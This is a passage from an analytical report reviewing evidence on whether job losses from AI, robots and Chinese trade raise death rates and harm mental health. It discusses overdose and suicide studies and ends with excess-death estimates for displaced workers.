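No country has yet lost jobs to AI on the scale of a recession, so whether such losses would also lower death rates has to be inferred. The main reason to expect a smaller fall in deaths is that recessions cut output along with jobs, whereas an employer that automates can produce as much as before with fewer people. Factories and lorries would keep running, and the data centres that run AI would need more electricity, some of it from burning fuel. If recessions save lives by making the air cleaner, much of that benefit could disappear.

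The people losing their jobs would also be different. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI employ graduates, and death rates did not fall in the Great Recession among people with more than a high school education. Well-paid office workers who lose their jobs may also, like manufacturing workers, struggle to find equally good ones.

AI displacement could still lower death rates somewhat. It would mostly happen in non-manufacturing industries, where job losses have been associated with lower death rates. Fewer commuters could mean fewer road deaths, and pollution from the power stations that supply data centres may be released far from the towns that lose office jobs. Large layoffs could also reduce spending enough to cause an ordinary recession, with the usual fall in pollution. Some laid-off workers might take jobs in care homes. Lasting growth might also improve health, since Ruhm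 found some evidence that the harm from short booms fades or disappears when growth continues.

AI displacement that leaves output growing would probably reduce other deaths by much less than a recession does. If it did not reduce them at all, displacing 10,000 to 20,000 workers in a population of one million would add roughly 20 to 80 deaths in the first year, under the same assumptions as before. The upper figure is 1% of all deaths, about as much as the death rate normally falls in a year, so the increase would probably not be noticeable from national death rates alone.

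## Did trade and industrial robots raise death rates where jobs vanished?

Trade and industrial robots probably did raise death rates in the parts of the United States where jobs vanished. The jobs lost to robots and Chinese imports did not come back, which makes these losses closer than recessions to what people fear from AI. From the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, deaths among working-age Americans, especially from drug overdoses, rose more in the places that lost the most jobs this way. In Germany, which installed more robots, one study found no clear effect on workers' mental health and another found that their mental health got worse. Researchers still disagree about how many of the American deaths were due to lost jobs and how many to the opioids that reached the same places in the same years.

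### How to measure a place's exposure

Studies of layoffs follow individual workers, so they miss harm to neighbours, shopkeepers and young people whom the factory would have hired. Studies of robots and trade compare whole places instead. Nobody recorded how many robots each county had, so researchers estimate the number from the industries the county had beforehand:

Eₐ = Σₛ wₐₛ × (Rₛ / Lₛ)

Here Eₐ is the exposure of area a, and wₐₛ is the share of its workers who were in industry s in an earlier base year. Rₛ is the number of robots the industry added nationwide, and Lₛ is how many thousands of people it employed in the base year. The sum runs over all industries.

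Suppose that car makers nationwide add 20 robots per 1,000 workers, food processors add 2 and nobody else adds any. Two counties each have 20% of their workers in factories, but in different industries:

| | Workers in car-making | Workers in food processing | Exposure (robots per 1,000 workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 15% | 5% | 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.1 |
| County B | 5% | 15% | 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3 |

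County A's exposure is 1.8 robots per 1,000 workers higher than County B's. If County A's death rate then rises by 9 per 100,000 people more than County B's, the estimated effect is 5 additional deaths per 100,000 people for each additional robot per 1,000 workers.

American firms may buy robots for reasons connected with health. If addiction made reliable workers scarce in the car industry, for example, car makers might automate sooner, and the drug problem would be the cause of the robots. To avoid this problem, researchers look at how many robots the same industries installed in Europe. European car makers had no reason to respond to addiction in Michigan, so if they automated too, the likely cause was better or cheaper robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used robot figures from nine European countries and American employment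 shares from 1970 to predict American exposure to robots, then used only the predicted part of that exposure. Its estimate of the increase in drug and alcohol deaths changed little, from 9.6% to 10.5%.

### Weaknesses of the method

The European figures show which industries had good technical reasons to automate, but not whether car towns and food-processing towns would have had the same death rates without robots. If opioids spread faster in car towns for unrelated reasons, the resulting deaths would look like harm from robots.

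One or two industries can also account for the whole result. Gihleb and colleagues found that electronics contributed by far the most to their estimates. Their study covers hundreds of areas, but in practice it is closer to a comparison of electronics towns with everywhere else. Reassuringly, the results held when they left out electronics firms, when they allowed electronics towns to follow a separate trend, and when they controlled for competition from China.

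It is useful to check whether exposed places were already getting worse before the shock. Gihleb and colleagues describe doing this for workplace injuries, where they found no such trend, but they don't describe doing it for deaths.

A town's death rate also rises when healthy young workers leave, even if nobody's risk of dying has changed. Like the studies of recessions, the method misses harm that reached every place equally.

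### Robots in the United States

The number of industrial robots in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, which eliminated between 400,000 and 750,000 jobs, according to estimates cited in *Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets* (O'Brien, 2023). *Death by Robots* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) used the regional method to study deaths over the same period. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, there were about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and about four more per 100,000 women of that age, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

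The average area gained about two robots per 1,000 workers, so the estimates imply about 16 additional deaths per 100,000 men in this age group and 8 per 100,000 women. In 2000, roughly 550 of every 100,000 American men of that age died, so the increase for men is about 3%. Drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart and circulatory disease all contributed, in proportions that varied with age and sex.

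These numbers are hard to explain by deaths among displaced workers alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo, cited in *You have been terminated*, estimate that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. At the upper figure, the robot would put 340 of every 100,000 men out of work. If all eight additional deaths were among those 340, their death rate would have to be about five times normal. Even if men in their late forties and early fifties lost jobs at twice the average rate, the death rate of those who lost jobs would have to be three times normal. The highest ratio in the Pennsylvania study of mass layoffs was about two, and only in the first year.

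The comparison is rough, because many men who lose a job find another and are not counted in the fall in employment, though their health may still suffer. But the gap is large enough to suggest that either robots also harm many people who were not displaced, or the estimate is too high. Both are plausible. Robots reduced wages as well as employment, and the Finnish finding on partners suggests that harm can spread within a household. The weaknesses of the method could also have inflated the estimate.

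O'Brien reports that robots raised overdose and suicide deaths more in states with less generous Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The effect on suicide was smaller where unemployment insurance was more generous or the minimum wage was higher. Robots raised overdose deaths more in "right-to-work" states, whose laws weaken unions, and in areas where doctors and pharmacies supplied more prescription opioids per person.

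States with generous benefits also tend to be richer and to have more graduates, and either of these differences, rather than the benefits, might have protected people. The pattern is consistent with benefits reducing the harm, but it is weaker evidence than a study of what happened when one state changed its rules.

### The contrast with Germany

Gihleb and colleagues studied the effects of robots in the United States in a later period, from 2005 to 2011, and compared the results with Germany. In the United States, an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5%. It also raised the number of days of poor mental health people reported each month by 15%, from 3.7 to about 4.3. The actual increase over those years was only 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 3% more of these deaths and 4% more days of poor mental health. There was no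 clear effect on suicide, though the suicide data covered only 542 counties.

The estimated increase in drug and alcohol deaths is uncertain because the paper gives their average rate as 390.6 per 100,000 people, which is about half the American death rate from all causes and cannot be right. If the only error is in the scale, the percentage increase still holds, but if the data include deaths from other causes, the result may have little to do with drugs or alcohol.

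The same increase in robots also cut annual workplace injuries by 1.2 per 100 workers, or about 16%, probably because machines took over dangerous and physically demanding tasks.

Gihleb and colleagues studied Germany using a survey that interviewed the same people every year. They estimated 6,228 people's exposure to robots from the industry each worked in in 1994, followed them until 2016, and compared each person with themselves at other times. More exposed workers were slightly less likely to have a disability or a physically demanding job. They were no less satisfied with their work or lives, and no more likely to have mentally stressful jobs. German industry added about 5.6 robots per 1,000 workers over the period, far more than in the American data.

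The most likely reason is that German workers kept their jobs. Research by Dauth and colleagues, which Gihleb and colleagues cite, found that robots caused no disruptive job losses in Germany. New service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing, and manufacturing workers who retrained were even less likely than others to become unemployed. Manufacturing employment fell mainly because young people entering the labour market went into other sectors.

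The American results, however, come from death records and questions about mental health, while the main German outcomes are about jobs and satisfaction. The German data don't include causes of death, so they could not have shown an increase in overdoses. Gihleb and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Abeliansky and Beulmann, which used similar German data with a different method and found that robots worsened mental health. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that robots were associated with worse mental health among factory workers aged 20 to 35 and 45 to 60, but not among those in between.

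The main German analysis also leaves out the people who matter most for comparison with AI today, those who would have entered a factory after 1994 but found no opening. At most, Germany's experience suggests that employers can automate without much harm to the workers they already have. It does not show whether reduced hiring harms the young people it affects.

### Trade with China

Competition from Chinese factories destroyed American manufacturing jobs faster than robots did, and a law passed in October 2000 makes the effects of that competition easier to isolate. Before then, the United States charged low tariffs on Chinese goods, but Congress could end the low rates every year, which would have raised tariffs sharply to rates set in 1930. The new law made the low rates permanent, so firms that had hesitated to move production to China could now do so without risking that increase.

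In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2018) measured each industry's exposure as the difference between the 1930 tariff and the low tariff. They then averaged these gaps for each county, weighting each industry by its share of the county's jobs in 1990. Nearly all the variation in the gaps comes from decisions made in 1930, so that variation cannot be a response to the economic or health problems of the 1990s.

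Overdose deaths followed similar trends in more and less exposed counties throughout the 1990s, then diverged after 2000. Pierce and Schott compared a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The more exposed county had two to three more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people, which is large relative to the 2000 average of five. The rise was mainly among white people of working age. Deaths from cancer, which should not respond quickly to job losses, did not change. Controlling for state laws on opioids made little difference to the results.

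Suicide and alcohol-related liver disease hardly rose, but a 2016 draft of *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* had reported more suicides in exposed counties, along with fewer fatal heart attacks. Because the suicide result changed between drafts, it is weak evidence either way. The overdose finding is firmer and remains the main result in the version Pierce and Schott published in 2020.

*When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) used a different measure, the growth of Chinese imports in each area's industries. It used imports to eight other rich countries to estimate the part of that growth due to China's own development. The study focused on adults aged 18 to 39 in 722 areas between 1990 and 2014. In 1990, 13% of these young adults worked in manufacturing, and a typical decade's growth in imports reduced that share by about one percentage point. Men and women lost similar numbers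 of factory jobs, but men lost more jobs overall. The share of men aged 18 to 25 neither working nor studying rose by 0.66 points relative to women.

In the same areas, men's deaths from drug and alcohol poisoning, HIV/AIDS and homicide rose considerably compared with women's. Fewer young people married, and more children lived in poverty with a single parent. These changes might help explain why deaths rose among people who never worked in a factory, though they could be separate results of the same job losses. The study also found that exposed areas had fewer men among their young adults. Some had probably moved away, and if the healthiest left first, the death rate among those who stayed would overstate the effect of the job losses.

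Schott said in the American Economic Association's *Numbing the China shock* (2020) that not much is known about why job losses from trade had such a severe effect on overdoses.

### Closed car plants and opioids

Plant closures have known dates, which makes it easier to tell whether job losses came before a rise in deaths. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* (Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues, 2019) covers 112 American counties that relied heavily on manufacturing and were near a car assembly plant in 1999. Plants closed near 29 of these counties between 2002 and 2009, while the plants near the other 83 stayed open until at least 2016.

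Before the closures, opioid deaths followed similar trends in both groups of counties. Afterwards they rose faster in the counties that had lost a plant, and by the fifth year those counties had 8.6 more deaths a year per 100,000 adults aged 18 to 65 than the others (95% interval 2.6 to 14.6). The paper reports this as an 85% increase, but it also gives a rate of 12 per 100,000 for the counties without a closure, which would make the increase about 72%.

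The increase was largest among white men aged 18 to 34, at 20 per 100,000. Many of them would have been too young for a long career at the plant, so some of the harm may come from losing the prospect of a good job. Counties less reliant on manufacturing had a much smaller increase, which could be due to chance. Venkataramani and colleagues found no sign that migration explained the result.

The main weakness is that plants closed in only ten local labour markets. If heroin dealers, or doctors who prescribed freely, happened to reach a few of these places shortly after a closure, the estimate would be too high. The Australian car shutdown brought no increase in mental health treatment, but workers there had far more support.

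### Despair or drug supply?

In 2015 the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton drew attention to rising deaths from drugs, suicide and alcohol among middle-aged white Americans. They argue that the main cause is a long decline in working-class life, with disadvantages in work and family building up over the years. Ruhm, whose work on recessions found the opposite of Brenner's, puts more weight on the supply of drugs, as do Janet Currie and her co-authors Jin and Schnell. On this view, overdoses rose because doctors prescribed far more opioids from the 1990s, and heroin and then stronger synthetic drugs followed.

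If Case and Deaton are right, deaths from suicide, alcohol and overdoses should all rise where good working-class jobs have disappeared. If opioid supply matters most, overdoses should rise wherever strong opioids become plentiful, even in places with plenty of work, and there is no reason to expect more suicides or alcohol deaths.

Findings on jobs and overdoses conflict. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study of 2006 data in which a 1% rise in a county's unemployment rate was associated with a 4.6% rise in overdose deaths, but places with high unemployment differ in many other ways. Janz (2020) reports that Ruhm found little effect of Chinese imports on opioid deaths, unlike Pierce and Schott.

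The car-plant study was designed to measure the effect of lost jobs, but it also provides some of the best evidence for the importance of drug supply. In the counties that kept their plants, opioid deaths rose from about 1 per 100,000 adults in 2001 to about 12 by the end of the decade. That increase was larger than the 8.6 deaths per 100,000 that closures added. Manufacturing was also shrinking in many of these counties, so the decline that Case and Deaton describe could have contributed, but it is unlikely to have raised deaths twelvefold in under ten years without a change in the drugs people could get.

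The size of the robot effect supports the same conclusion. Penn LDI gives a figure of 12% for the effect of robots on overdose deaths among working-age adults between 1993 and 2007, but it is unclear whether robots raised these deaths by 12% or account for 12% of the increase. Overdose deaths nationwide more than doubled in those years, so on either reading most of the increase had other causes.

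The evidence on suicide and alcohol is mixed. The study of robots between 1993 and 2007 found more suicides, but Gihleb and colleagues did not, and Pierce and Schott's later draft found little change in suicide or liver disease. These results count somewhat against Case and Deaton's account. But liver disease usually becomes fatal only after many years of heavy drinking, so a study that ends in 2013 could miss many of those deaths.

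Drug supply cannot be the whole explanation either. Displaced men in Denmark and Finland died more often from suicide and alcohol, and neither country had an opioid epidemic like the American one. The American increases also began after the trade law and after the plant closures, and that timing is hard to explain by supply unless drugs happened to reach the exposed places just then.

Robots raised overdose deaths more where prescription opioids were more plentiful. This is the most useful result for settling the dispute, because it suggests that lost work and drug supply make each other's effects worse. Disability benefits may be one link between them. Pierce and Schott found that more people claimed these benefits in the counties exposed to trade, and in the United States long-term claimants get public health insurance, which pays for prescriptions. A laid-off worker with a bad back might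 therefore have found it easier to get opioids than a new job, but nobody has shown how often this happened.

Supply probably explains most of the national increase in overdoses, and lost jobs explain part of why some places suffered much more than others.

### When the lost jobs are in offices

If this reading is right, overdose deaths after large-scale AI displacement would depend a good deal on which drugs were available. Illegal opioids are much stronger now than in the years the robot and trade studies cover, so the same increase in drug use would kill more people. Treating addiction and preventing overdoses could avoid many of these deaths, even if governments could do nothing about the layoffs.

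Office workers who lose their jobs would also differ from the factory workers in these studies. Robots and trade mostly displaced workers without degrees, who already had higher death rates from drugs and alcohol. Many office workers exposed to AI are graduates, with more savings and a lower risk of such deaths to begin with, so the same relative increase in risk would cause fewer deaths.

Most clerical and customer service workers are women. Autor and colleagues found that when imports hit industries that mainly employed women, young men's employment rose relative to women's, and marriage did not decline as it did when men's industries were hit. The robot study found about half as many additional deaths among women as among men. If AI displaces clerical and customer service workers, the social breakdown might therefore be milder than it was after men lost factory jobs, though losing a woman's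 wage could do more harm today than in the 1990s because more households depend on it.

Robots also prevented injuries, which offset some of the harm to health. AI would prevent far fewer injuries in offices, where few people get hurt.

Geography matters most if Case and Deaton are right, because the decline they describe affects whole communities. A car plant could dominate a town, but most office jobs are in or near cities with many other employers. A displaced accountant in Chicago can look for work without moving, and the local shops will survive. But similar jobs may be disappearing across the country, and then living in a large city would help less. The places most like the car towns would be smaller ones where a single call centre or insurer employs a large share of the workforce.

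## What does AI do to the mental health of people who have not been laid off?

Many more workers worry about losing their jobs to AI than have lost them to it. In a 2023 survey of Chinese workers aged 18 to 35, about a third rated the chance of a machine taking their job at the middle of the scale or higher (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Perceived risk of technological displacement and mental health among young workers*). Fear of losing a job seems to harm mental health, but how much is unclear, and studies of AI in particular have found small effects or none.

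Hardly anyone has studied what AI does to the health of young people who cannot get a first job, so most of the evidence comes from people who started work in past recessions. Their death rates also rose, but only 15 to 20 years after they started work.

### Fear of losing a job

Job insecurity is a worker's own sense that they may lose their job. The most serious outcome researchers have linked to it is suicide. *Perceived job insecurity and risk of suicide and suicide attempts* (Blomqvist, Virtanen and colleagues, 2022) used surveys from 1991 to 2003 in which 65,571 Swedish employees said whether they were under threat of dismissal. About 13% said they were. Over an average follow-up of 19 years, 38 of every 10,000 threatened workers died by suicide, compared with 24 of every 10,000 others. After adjustment for age, sex, family, education and country of birth, the hazard ratio was 1.49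 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.20).

More than 99.6% of the threatened workers did not die by suicide, and the threat of job loss probably does not explain all 14 of the additional deaths per 10,000 people. Only 33 threatened workers died by suicide, so chance could have affected the result a good deal. The survey asked each person only once, and some threatened workers must have later lost their jobs, so part of the increase may come from job loss itself. Earlier mental illness is a less likely explanation, since adjusting for it barely changed the result.

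The threatened workers were, however, no more likely to be treated by a hospital or specialist after a suicide attempt. In the study, 896 people received such treatment, over five times the number who died by suicide. Blomqvist and colleagues suggest that people who attempt suicide and people who die by it are partly different groups. That may be true, but the result still makes the link with deaths less convincing.

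*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (Magnusson Hanson, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) pooled the research and found a 64% higher risk of suicide among people with insecure jobs, compared with 127% among people who had lost a job. The researchers rate the certainty of the 64% figure as low. They list three studies of job insecurity, including the Swedish one. The other two had fewer than 200 people each, and one of these, from Hungary, found an implausibly large, nearly sixfold risk.

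There is more evidence on depression and distress, but cause and effect are harder to separate because depressed people may expect the worst about their jobs. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* followed 965 employed Swedish women aged 35 or under. Those who felt insecure in their jobs had slightly more depressive symptoms two years later, after accounting for their initial symptoms. Depressive symptoms also predicted later insecurity, about 60% as strongly, but that association could have been due to chance. The study suggests that insecurity harms mental health, but does not rule out that depression also increases insecurity.

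One way around the problem is to study worry caused by events outside workers' control. *Employment insecurity and employees' health in Denmark* describes a study by Reichert and Tauchmann (2017), who followed German workers and found that when employers cut staff, the remaining workers became more worried about their jobs and their mental health declined. If worry explains the whole decline, becoming insecure moves a typical worker from the 50th to the 35th percentile of mental health.

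That is a fall of about 0.39 standard deviations, twice the effect that Sterud and colleagues found for unemployment itself. Fearing the loss of a job seems unlikely to be twice as harmful as losing it. Staff cuts also leave the remaining workers with more to do and separate them from friends, so worry probably explains only part of the decline.

Caroli and Godard (2016), in *Does job insecurity deteriorate health?*, predicted the insecurity of European workers from how often American firms in the same industry dismiss people and how well each country's law protects jobs, neither of which a worker's own health can affect. In a simple comparison, insecure workers had worse health on almost every measure. When they used only the predicted part of insecurity, the effect was clear only for skin problems and for headaches or eyestrain. According to the Danish manuscript, however, this method generally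 gave larger estimates, so the other effects became unclear because the margins of error grew, and the study cannot show that insecurity is harmless.

Research on older workers in the United States found more harm. *Whistle While You Work* used downsizing and changes in employment in each state's industries to predict job insecurity, and found that insecurity raised stress at work and the risk of clinical depression. Its use of downsizing creates the same difficulty as in the German study. But the British evidence also shows that people become distressed once they expect their job to end, so insecurity probably does some harm.

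Workers who think they could easily find another job suffer less from job insecurity, according to research by Green (2011) that the Danish manuscript cites. This could make the fear of AI worse than the fear of an ordinary layoff. An accountant whose firm is struggling can hope to move to a competitor, but one who expects software to do the work may think every firm will soon need fewer accountants.

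### Workers whose jobs are exposed to robots or AI

Measures of job insecurity show how workers feel but not whether technology is the cause. Other studies test whether workers with more technology around them have worse mental health.

The clearest evidence of harm concerns robots. *Are they coming for us?* (Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner, 2024) combined a German household survey with the number of robots in 14 manufacturing sectors from 2002 to 2018. Mental health declined more in sectors that used more robots, mainly because workers worried about their jobs and felt they achieved less at work. People close to retirement and those in low-skilled or routine jobs fared worst. *Humans vs. machines?* (2024), a summary from the researchers' university, WU Vienna, suggests that workers feel less connected to the final product when machines do more of the work.

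The study measures actual robot use in each worker's industry and, like the studies of American towns, uses an instrumental variable to separate the effect of robots from other changes. That makes it better evidence of cause than an opinion survey. But it assigns every worker in a sector the same robot figure, so it has only 14 sectors to compare. Gihleb and colleagues, who used the same German survey, found no loss of satisfaction with work or life.

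Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella later used the same survey to study AI. They compared workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after 2015, when German firms began to adopt it more widely. *How exposure to artificial intelligence affects worker well-being* (IZA, 2023), a summary of the study's first version, reports that exposed workers became less satisfied with their jobs and lives and more worried about job security and money. It reports no detectable effect on mental health, anxiety or depression.

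In the version published in 2025, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, Giuntella, König and Stella found no sizeable harm to wellbeing either. They found a small fall in satisfaction only when they used workers' own reports of their exposure to AI. Exposed workers reported slightly better physical health, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

The study compares trends over time, so it is better evidence of cause than a single survey. But it measures exposure by occupation, which does not show whether a particular worker's employer had adopted AI. The data end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The study is good evidence that earlier kinds of AI did little harm to German workers, who have strong job protection, but we can learn little from it about AI agents that can do a day's programming.

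More recent data cover more countries but are weaker evidence of cause and effect. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found that workers exposed to AI systems, automated tracking or task allocation by algorithm had slightly lower life satisfaction and felt slightly less secure financially. It did not find that feeling threatened explained the link. Some of these workers may be less satisfied because they dislike being monitored, not because they fear losing their jobs.

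Studies in China disagree even on whether robots harm or improve workers' mental health. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that where there were more robots, factory workers' mental health was very slightly worse and other workers' was slightly better. *Transformation to Industrial Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Mental Health*, which also measures robots despite its title, found that they improved mental health by raising wages and shortening hours. All these results could plausibly be explained by the technology itself mattering less than how employers use it, but no study has tested this directly.

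### Workers who feel threatened by AI

In the Chinese survey of young workers, Yang and colleagues asked 1,532 people how likely AI, robots or automation were to replace them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and to rate their current psychological state from 1 to 10. The average psychological rating was 8.24. After adjusting for physical health, income, education and other characteristics, they found that each additional point of perceived risk was associated with a psychological rating 0.10 points lower. Someone who thought replacement was certain would therefore rate their mental health about 0.4 points lower than someone who thought it impossible, a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

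This difference is small, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the survey cannot show what caused it. Everyone answered both questions at the same time, and an anxious person is likely to give gloomier answers to each. The researchers attributed about 37% of the link to people's expectation of becoming unemployed within six months, but poor mental health could also cause that expectation.

The estimated link is also stronger among workers without higher education (a coefficient of −0.16, compared with −0.05 for graduates), but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, it fits poorly with the worry about generative AI, which mostly affects graduate work. The question did not separate AI from robots, so a warehouse worker may have been thinking of robots.

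Studies in this area typically have weak designs. Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, found 216 relevant sources on AI's dangers to workers. Only 89 were primary research, and most of these surveyed people at a single point in time.

Interviews can show what the fear is like, but not how common it is. For *Psychological impacts of AI-induced job displacement among Indian IT professionals*, Sharma, Deb and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people from four Indian cities for 45 to 60 minutes each. Some had lost their jobs to automation. Others still had jobs but had been moved to less skilled work or left without a project for long periods. They described shock, constant worry about the future and withdrawal from other people. Many felt betrayed by their employer and felt they had lost part of who they were.

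These accounts come from people the researchers chose because they had been through a disruption, some of whom recommended one another. The researchers did not interview similar workers who had lost jobs for other reasons, so we cannot tell which feelings are specific to AI. The questions may also have shaped the answers, since one was about how people's identity had changed. A panel of 20 experts later endorsed the themes, but did not add any first-hand accounts.

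### "AI replacement dysfunction"

In *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, McNamara and Thornton (2025), of the University of Florida's psychiatry department, propose a clinical name for this distress. They describe AIRD, which is not an official diagnosis, as an intense and persistent fear of losing one's job to AI or becoming obsolete, severe enough to interfere with daily life. The symptoms include anxiety, insomnia, hopelessness, feelings of worthlessness and the loss of an identity built around work.

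The proposal has very little evidence behind it. McNamara and Thornton report no data on patients. They cite surveys that link worry about technology with stress and poor sleep, but the surveys do not show that people with these worries have a distinct condition. They also offer a questionnaire, which they say still needs to be validated. It has five statements, each scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 10 or more may indicate distress that a clinician should explore.

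A translator could reach a score of 10 without being ill. She might give 4 points to worrying that AI will replace her profession, 4 to feeling that her skills are becoming obsolete, and 2 to having trouble imagining a meaningful future in her career. All three answers could reflect an accurate view of the market for translation.

The main objection to the proposed diagnosis is that it gives a medical name to a reasonable fear. Psychiatric Times' *Artificial Intelligence, Job Loss, and the Psychiatric Significance of Work* (2026) does not discuss the diagnosis, but it warns psychiatrists against medicalising distress that is an expected reaction to a real threat, because doing so can obscure the problem. It does not play down the suffering, and notes that some psychiatrists treat involuntary job loss as an emergency.

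McNamara and Thornton partly anticipate the objection. They call such fears legitimate and tell clinicians to rule out depression, anxiety disorders and other causes first. But doctors can already diagnose adjustment disorder in people whose distress after a stressful event is out of proportion or disabling. A separate diagnosis would be useful only if its patients needed different care, and the treatments McNamara and Thornton suggest, such as cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, already exist. Their better point is that patients may complain of poor sleep without mentioning their work, but doctors can ask about work without a new diagnosis.

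### Young people who cannot get a first job

There is almost no direct evidence about the health of young people who have missed out on jobs because of AI. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 28 students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. As a group, they scored 4.5 out of 7 for career stress caused by AI, where 4 is neutral, and 11 scored 5 or higher. Several worried that junior programming jobs were vanishing, and international students feared losing the chance to stay in Canada. The students volunteered, so they may be more worried than their classmates, and the survey did not measure mental illness.

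Studies of recessions give a better idea of what could follow. When few firms are hiring, graduates accept worse jobs at worse employers, and the effect on pay can last for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian men who left college when unemployment was five percentage points higher earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten, largely because the men moved to better employers.

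The effects on health take much longer to appear. In *Socioeconomic Decline and Death* (2020), Schwandt and von Wachter compared Americans who reached working age when unemployment was high with those who did so in better years. They assigned each person a starting year based on when they were born rather than when they found work, because unhealthy people may take longer to get a job.

People who came of age in the deep recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties, and the gap grew until they were 50. Heart disease, lung cancer, liver disease and drug overdoses accounted for much of the increase. They also earned less in middle age and were more likely to be divorced and to have no children. Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that the roughly four-point rise in unemployment in 1982 shortened their lives by six to nine months on average, although most of them,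 like most displaced workers, did not die any earlier.

Smoking and heavy drinking take decades to kill, which could explain why deaths rise long after most of the pay gap has closed. A poor start may also have delayed or damaged marriages. The estimate depends heavily on one generation, whose members were in their thirties and forties when doctors began prescribing far more opioids. The same bad start in another era might have led to fewer overdoses.

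*Unemployment and mental health scarring during the life course* (Strandh, Winefield and colleagues, 2014) tracked more than 1,000 school-leavers from one Swedish industrial town from age 16 to 42. Those who had themselves been unemployed when young had worse mental health at 21, 30 and 42. A single spell of unemployment later in life did not show the same lasting association. Selection is a serious concern here, because teenagers who are already struggling find it harder to get work. The American study avoids that problem but cannot show which individuals were out of work, so the two studies complement each other.

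### Are these young people like recession graduates?

Young people today face a much narrower problem than those who looked for work in the 1982 recession. US unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, compared with 4.0% in November 2026. In 1982, a young person who could not find one kind of job could not easily find another. A computer science graduate who cannot get a programming job today can probably find other work, perhaps in a shop or a school, and so have an income and colleagues. That should make the harm smaller than in a deep recession, at least for those who find work.

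The harm could also last longer than a recession's. Graduates recover from recessions by moving to the jobs they missed once firms start hiring again. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior posts, there may be no better employer to move to, and a degree in the field will be worth less each year. How long the harm lasts depends on whether employers hire fewer beginners for a few years or permanently, and four years of payroll data are not enough to tell.

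Low unemployment may also make being out of work harder to bear, since joblessness tends to hurt less when it is common. But graduates usually have low death rates, so a bad start would probably cause fewer deaths among them than it did in the whole generation of 1982.

Recession studies are evidence that a bad start to a career can damage health for decades, but they are weaker evidence of how much damage AI will do. To measure AI's effect, researchers could compare people who graduated in AI-exposed subjects before and after 2022 with graduates in other subjects, including those who never found work in their field. Differences in depression might be visible within a few years. Differences in deaths would take much longer to appear, since someone who graduated at 22 in 2024 will not be 38 until 2040.

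## How large could the toll of AI job loss be?

The toll depends mostly on how many people AI displaces, which nobody can predict with much confidence. If displaced workers fared like the people in studies of closures and mass layoffs, a reasonable central estimate is about 700 excess deaths over ten years for every 100,000 workers displaced, on top of roughly 4,000 deaths that would have happened anyway. None of the estimates here is a forecast, because they all assume that the displacement happens.

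### The calculation

The number of excess deaths is approximately:

excess deaths = N × m × (HR − 1) × T

N is the number of displaced workers, m is the share of them who would normally die in a year, HR is the hazard ratio, and T is the number of years the higher risk lasts.

Zellers and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.17 for death in the first ten years after the Finnish layoffs, and the Danish study found the same increase for men over ten years. If 100,000 workers were displaced and 400 of them would normally die each year, that ratio would mean another 68 deaths a year, or 680 over ten years. About 95,300 of the workers would then still be alive, instead of 96,000.

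Official statistics suggest the round figure of 400 is about right. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, about 160 of every 100,000 Americans aged 25 to 34 died in 2022. The rate was 255 at ages 35 to 44, 455 at 45 to 54 and 990 at 55 to 64. The average across these ages is about 460, which would raise the estimate from 680 to 780. That average is probably too high for people in steady jobs, because it includes people who are too ill to work. In the Danish study, only about 250 of every 100,000 comparison men died each year, which would lower the estimate to 425 excess deaths.

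The official rates also show how much age matters. Someone who loses a job at 45 spends the next ten years in the 45-to-54 band, so that band's rate applies throughout.

| Age at job loss | Usual deaths in ten years, per 100,000 | Excess deaths at a ratio of 1.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,600 | 270 |
| 35 | 2,550 | 430 |
| 45 | 4,550 | 770 |
| 55 | 9,900 | 1,680 |

The true differences are probably smaller, since job loss raises the risk proportionately more for younger workers. With a ratio of 1.3 at age 25 and 1.1 at age 55, there would be 480 and 990 excess deaths, respectively.

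American men of working age die at roughly 1.7 times the rate of women. At the same hazard ratio of 1.17, 100,000 displaced men would have about 990 excess deaths and 100,000 displaced women about 580. But Gathmann and colleagues found no increase after women lost their jobs, which would put the figure for women close to zero. About 39% of the displaced workers in Zellers and colleagues' study were women, so the 1.17 is an average of the two sexes and may be too high for layoffs among clerical staff, most of whom are women. But the formula leaves out deaths among displaced workers' partners. If partners account for 40% of the deaths, as Gathmann and colleagues estimate for displaced men, 680 deaths among the men would mean about 1,130 in total.

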